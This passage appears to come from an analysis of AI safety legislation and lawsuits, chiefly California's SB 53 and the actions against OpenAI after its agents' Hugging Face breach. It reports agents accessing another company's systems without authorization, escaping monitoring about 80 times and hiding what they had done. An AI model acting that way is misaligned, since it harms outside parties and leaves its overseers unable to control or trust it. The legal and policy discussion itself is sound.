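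Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits from 2028. California asks a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so a company that barely uses them could perhaps comply by saying so. A compulsory audit would remove that option, but it will have the same weakness as the audits in the White House accord if the auditor only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework.

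These state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The federal government could replace the state laws with a stronger national rule or with almost no regulation.

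### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while SB 53 was in force, but the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is partly because the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents arguably met this second definition, since they tried to hide what they had done.

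Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the attack, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's anti-hacking law. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's computers without authorization. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated it wouldn't. OpenAI called the attack serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

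LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused its agents to do so, and this claim doesn't depend on any promise. A California law in force since January bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", a defence OpenAI might otherwise try (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Another difficulty is that the law on autonomous AI refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST says that, as far as it knows, it hasn't been hacked. The group is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to a harmful practice,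 so LASST may be able to meet it that way.

The state can sue more easily, because the attorney general can use the same law without having lost anything. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped while assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

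An assurance about how a company already tests its models is easier to challenge than a promise for the future. A court can compare the claim of "constant oversight" with OpenAI's records from July, without guessing what executives intended. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. It is less certain whether customers took the assurance to cover every experimental test.

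OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point may affect whether the lawsuit is fair, but it doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has tested either side's claims.

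Bonta wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the penalties would come to about $200,000. Courts can count more violations when a company has misled the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, with each misleading communication counted as a separate violation.

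OpenAI gave the figure of 80 in its answers to the attorney general. That is higher than the number the company had disclosed publicly, so legal pressure had produced new information before the case began. Bonta complains that OpenAI left most of his detailed questions unanswered. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to hand over documents.

Other states are testing deception claims over ChatGPT itself. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that it had misrepresented the product's safety, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If a court agreed, executives would have to consider the risk to their own money as well as the company's before telling the public that a product was safe.

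### Promises to investors

SB 53 excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage, so investors who lose money after a company breaks a safety promise have to rely on securities law. A company that knowingly or recklessly misleads people when it sells them shares can already be liable. Once it sells shares to the public, buyers can also sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in the registration documents, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was innocent.

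The sums can be much larger than under SB 53. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each and states in its prospectus that it has never released a model without completing its safety tests. If that statement is false and the shares fall to $70, buyers could claim up to $3 billion, less any part of the fall that the company can prove had other causes. Anthropic has drafted a prospectus, so this liability may soon apply to a frontier developer.

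Investors and regulators have used safety claims in this way in other industries. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. Vale agreed to pay nearly $56 million. Its statements were specific enough to check, including a claim that all its dams had been certified as stable.

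General statements of principle are much harder to sue over. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, shareholders claimed that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code was "inherently aspirational". But the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors may be able to sue over an opinion if the company left out facts showing it had little basis for it. A developer that told investors "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would risk a lawsuit if its own staff had just reported the opposite.

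Securities law protects investors, so it is an imperfect way to protect everyone else. If a company skips a safety test, releases its model early and makes a larger profit, its shareholders may have nothing to complain about. They have a claim only if the truth comes out and the share price falls.

### Does liability make promises vaguer?

If a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a clear promise, its lawyers will suggest a less clear one. "We will not release a model that fails this test" becomes "we consider test results when making release decisions". The company may not have changed its procedure, but nobody can prove a breach. It might also remove the promise altogether. Either change would give the public less to rely on, even though the law was meant to make companies keep their promises.

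The evidence from AI is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks, which suggests that the new laws haven't made companies say less overall. But four of the five had also weakened or dropped their most demanding promises, the pledges to pause.

It is hard to tell how much liability contributed to this. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which looks suspicious, but it cited competition as the reason. In April 2025, months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits the objection better, because OpenAI settled on the less demanding reading of its framework just as a model was about to trigger the stricter one. It might have done so without the law, too.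 A researcher could learn more by counting how often successive frameworks use "will" and how often "may" or "aim to", and comparing developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't.

A vague promise gives a company only limited protection. LASST's lawsuit would be the same if OpenAI had never published a safety framework, because the law against hacking applies whether or not a company has promised anything. Large customers may also insist on specific terms before they buy.

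The best reply to the objection is that a law can require companies to make the promise. A large developer can't avoid SB 53 by deleting its framework, since having none is also a violation. But the law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, so it is better at preventing companies from skipping a subject than from being vague about it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

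A stricter law could specify the questions a developer must answer. American financial regulators did something similar for privacy in 2009, when they introduced a standard form for banks. On it, a bank states, yes or no, whether it shares customers' data for each of several purposes and whether customers can limit the sharing. On an equivalent form for AI, a developer might have to state whether it will release a model that has crossed the developer's own danger threshold before the safeguards are in place. A company could still answer yes, but it would have to say so publicly, and a "no" would be easy to enforce.

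Fixed questions could become outdated as the technology changes. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, and legislators could have the form reviewed at the same time. OpenAI fought the first version of the law but now wants California to toughen it, so at least one large developer may be open to more specific duties if its rivals have to accept them too.
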